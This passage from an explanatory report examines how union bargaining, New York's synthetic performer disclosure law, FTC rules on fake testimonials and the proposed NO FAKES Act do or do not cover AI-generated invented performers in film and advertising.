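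Actors refusing to be scanned would hurt a producer who wants replicas, but not one who wants an invented face. Equity could still offer to end the refusal in exchange for terms on synthetic performers. The data requests reach further than SAG-AFTRA's contracts, because data protection law applies to companies that have never signed a union agreement. But they give actors only information, not payment or a role. The law firm CMS reports that the British government is considering a new right over a person's digital likeness. That right would help an actor whom viewers recognised in a character, but probably not one whose pictures were only used as training data.

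### AI studios and the films they sell

An online creator who generates every character at home doesn't need actors, so SAG-AFTRA's members can't put pressure on them by refusing to work. A company like Particle6 is slightly more exposed, because it planned to recruit directors, writers and editors for *Misaligned*. But those workers have their own unions, and SAG-AFTRA can't order them to refuse the work. Unless Particle6 signs a SAG-AFTRA contract, it doesn't have to justify Norwood's role to the union.

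Websites can restrict what creators publish. America's Work Force Union Podcast describes a YouTube programme that searches uploaded videos for the likenesses of performers who opt in. When it finds a match, the performer can block the video, have it taken down or earn money from it. The programme can only search for real people's faces, so it doesn't help an actor who has lost work to an invented performer.

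The union has more leverage when an AI studio tries to sell a finished film to a signatory streaming service, because the service needs actors for its other productions. But the value test concerns the use of a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play, and the roles are already filled by the time the service sees the film. Residuals give the union a continuing claim when another company shows a film made with union actors, but a synthetic cast earns none.

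The service's position would be weaker if it had paid for the film in advance, approved the script and chosen the lead. An arbitrator could then decide that it was really the producer, regardless of the sale agreement's terms. Many deals fall between these two cases. For example, a company may promise to buy a film on delivery but set conditions on its length, budget or stars. The union's claim is stronger when the buyer has more control over casting.

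When the contract comes up for renewal in 2030, SAG-AFTRA could ask distributors to pay a fee on any film with synthetic performers, whoever made it. A ban on films from non-signatory companies would probably break the 1959 law on boycotts. The fee would be safer, but it could still be challenged because the distributor never controlled the casting. The Association of Talent Agents lists no such fee in its summary of the 2026 contract.

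### New York's disclosure law

Laws can bind companies that have never dealt with a union. Since 9 June 2026, New York has required advertisers to label advertisements that contain synthetic performers. SAG-AFTRA was the law's biggest supporter, according to Huamani (2026) in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* reports that this was the only state law of its kind that summer, though California was considering a similar bill.

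The statute, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset intended to give the impression of a performance by a human who isn't recognisable as any real person. Generative AI or "a software algorithm" must have created, reproduced or modified the asset. This definition is broader than the union's three. It has no condition about the voice, so it covers a generated face that speaks with a hired actor's voice, which the union's definitions all exclude. It may also cover a digital human that effects artists have modelled by hand, but no court has tested that.

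Anyone who sells a product or service and creates an advertisement for it must "conspicuously" disclose a synthetic performer if they have actual knowledge that the advertisement contains one. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, concludes that the brand is primarily responsible, not an outside agency. An earlier draft also counted what the brand's agents and employees knew, but the legislature removed those words. A brand might therefore escape the penalty if its agency never told it that a performer was synthetic.

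The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The statute doesn't specify whether a violation is an advertisement, a showing or a day, so the American Association of Advertising Agencies was right on this point when it complained of "compliance uncertainty" before the law passed. If a company makes 40 versions of an unlabelled commercial and each counts separately, it owes $196,000. If the campaign counts as one violation, it owes $1,000, about a quarter of what a union advertiser pays for one synthetic performer in a year of streaming.

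The law does not name an enforcement authority. Croke Fairchild expects the state attorney general to enforce it, but as of 31 August 2026 the firm knew of no guidance from that office and no major lawsuit challenging the law. An advertiser could argue that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. The federal government might also challenge the law. Hours after New York's governor signed the bill on 11 December 2025, the White House issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, though lawyers disagree about whether the order covers a disclosure rule.

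Films and programmes need no disclosure. Their advertisements are also exempt if they use the synthetic performer in a way consistent with the work. A trailer for *Misaligned* could show Norwood in the lead without a disclosure, but a phone company that used the character to sell handsets would need one. The law also exempts audio advertisements and those in which AI only translates a human performer's words.

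A label may lose an advertiser some goodwill, as YouGov's British survey suggests, but it doesn't require the advertiser to hire or pay anyone. A company willing to disclose that its cast is synthetic can comply by adding a line of text.

Federal rules are much stricter for customer testimonials. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, bans fabricated ones. Croke Fairchild warns that a product endorsement from an AI-generated "customer" is illegal even with a label. The furniture shop could show its synthetic customer sitting on the sofa, but could not have the character claim to have bought it.

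### Why the NO FAKES Act would miss invented performers

SAG-AFTRA's main request to Congress is the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone a property right in their own voice and visual likeness. People could sue over unauthorised digital replicas and have websites remove them. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) covers only replicas that are "readily identifiable" as the voice or likeness of an individual, which it defines as "a human being, living or dead". An invented performer isn't identifiable as any real person, so nobody would have a right to enforce.

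The bill could still apply to a character its makers intended as original if viewers recognise it as a particular actor. A maker who did not know about the resemblance would generally not be liable at first, because the version introduced in May 2026 requires actual knowledge or wilful avoidance of it. The bill would not cover a character blended from so many faces that none is recognisable.

That version also targets software designed mainly to copy specifically identified people without permission. A general video generator that can produce a stranger's face on request isn't designed mainly to do that. The same limit applies to many state laws already in force. Byte Back (2026) counts eight states with statutes on AI-generated replicas of a person's voice or likeness, some of which protect only performers, celebrities or the dead.

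If the bill passed, it could slightly increase the appeal of synthetic performers, because film-makers would need a written licence to use an actor's likeness but not to invent a face. The May version also limits licences granted by living adults to ten years for most purposes, except under union contracts that already deal with replicas.

The NO FAKES Act has not become law. The current bill is the fourth version in about three years, starting with a discussion draft in 2023, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. SAG-AFTRA's open letter supporting the bill had 16,000 signatures by mid-June (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*). Two days after that report, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously, according to its sponsors (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill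 to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*).

On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass the NO FAKES Act through the full Senate by unanimous consent, a procedure that any single senator can stop. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected that it might restrict satire and other free speech, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). On 21 November Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, was still urging Congress to pass the bill (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

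### Was collective bargaining faster and more effective?

Crabtree-Ireland's claim that bargaining has been the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI is easiest to defend on speed. The advertising contract had a payment rule for synthetic performers 14 months before New York's labelling law took effect. Union actors in film and television have had consent rules for replicas since late 2023, while Congress is still debating similar rights for everyone.

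Bargaining is fast mainly when a contract is due for renewal. The value test took effect with the new contract, less than five months after talks opened, but the union had waited more than two years for those talks. New York's law took effect a year after it was introduced. The state can amend the law at any time, but the studios do not have to reopen the test before 2030.

Whether bargaining is the most effective way to regulate synthetic performers depends on the production. Bargaining has so far produced the most demanding general rules, but they bind only the companies that have signed. A signatory film producer must give notice, explain what the synthetic performer adds and bargain for about 26 days, and risks damages. New York requires only a label from advertisers, but its rule also covers a non-union furniture shop. The federal ban on fake testimonials is stricter than any of the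 union's rules on synthetic performers.

Strict contracts could also lead studios to buy more finished films from companies that haven't signed them. A statute could bind those companies. At the Washington summit where he praised collective bargaining, Crabtree-Ireland also asked Congress to pass a bill, according to Swezey, but it protects only real people's voices and likenesses.
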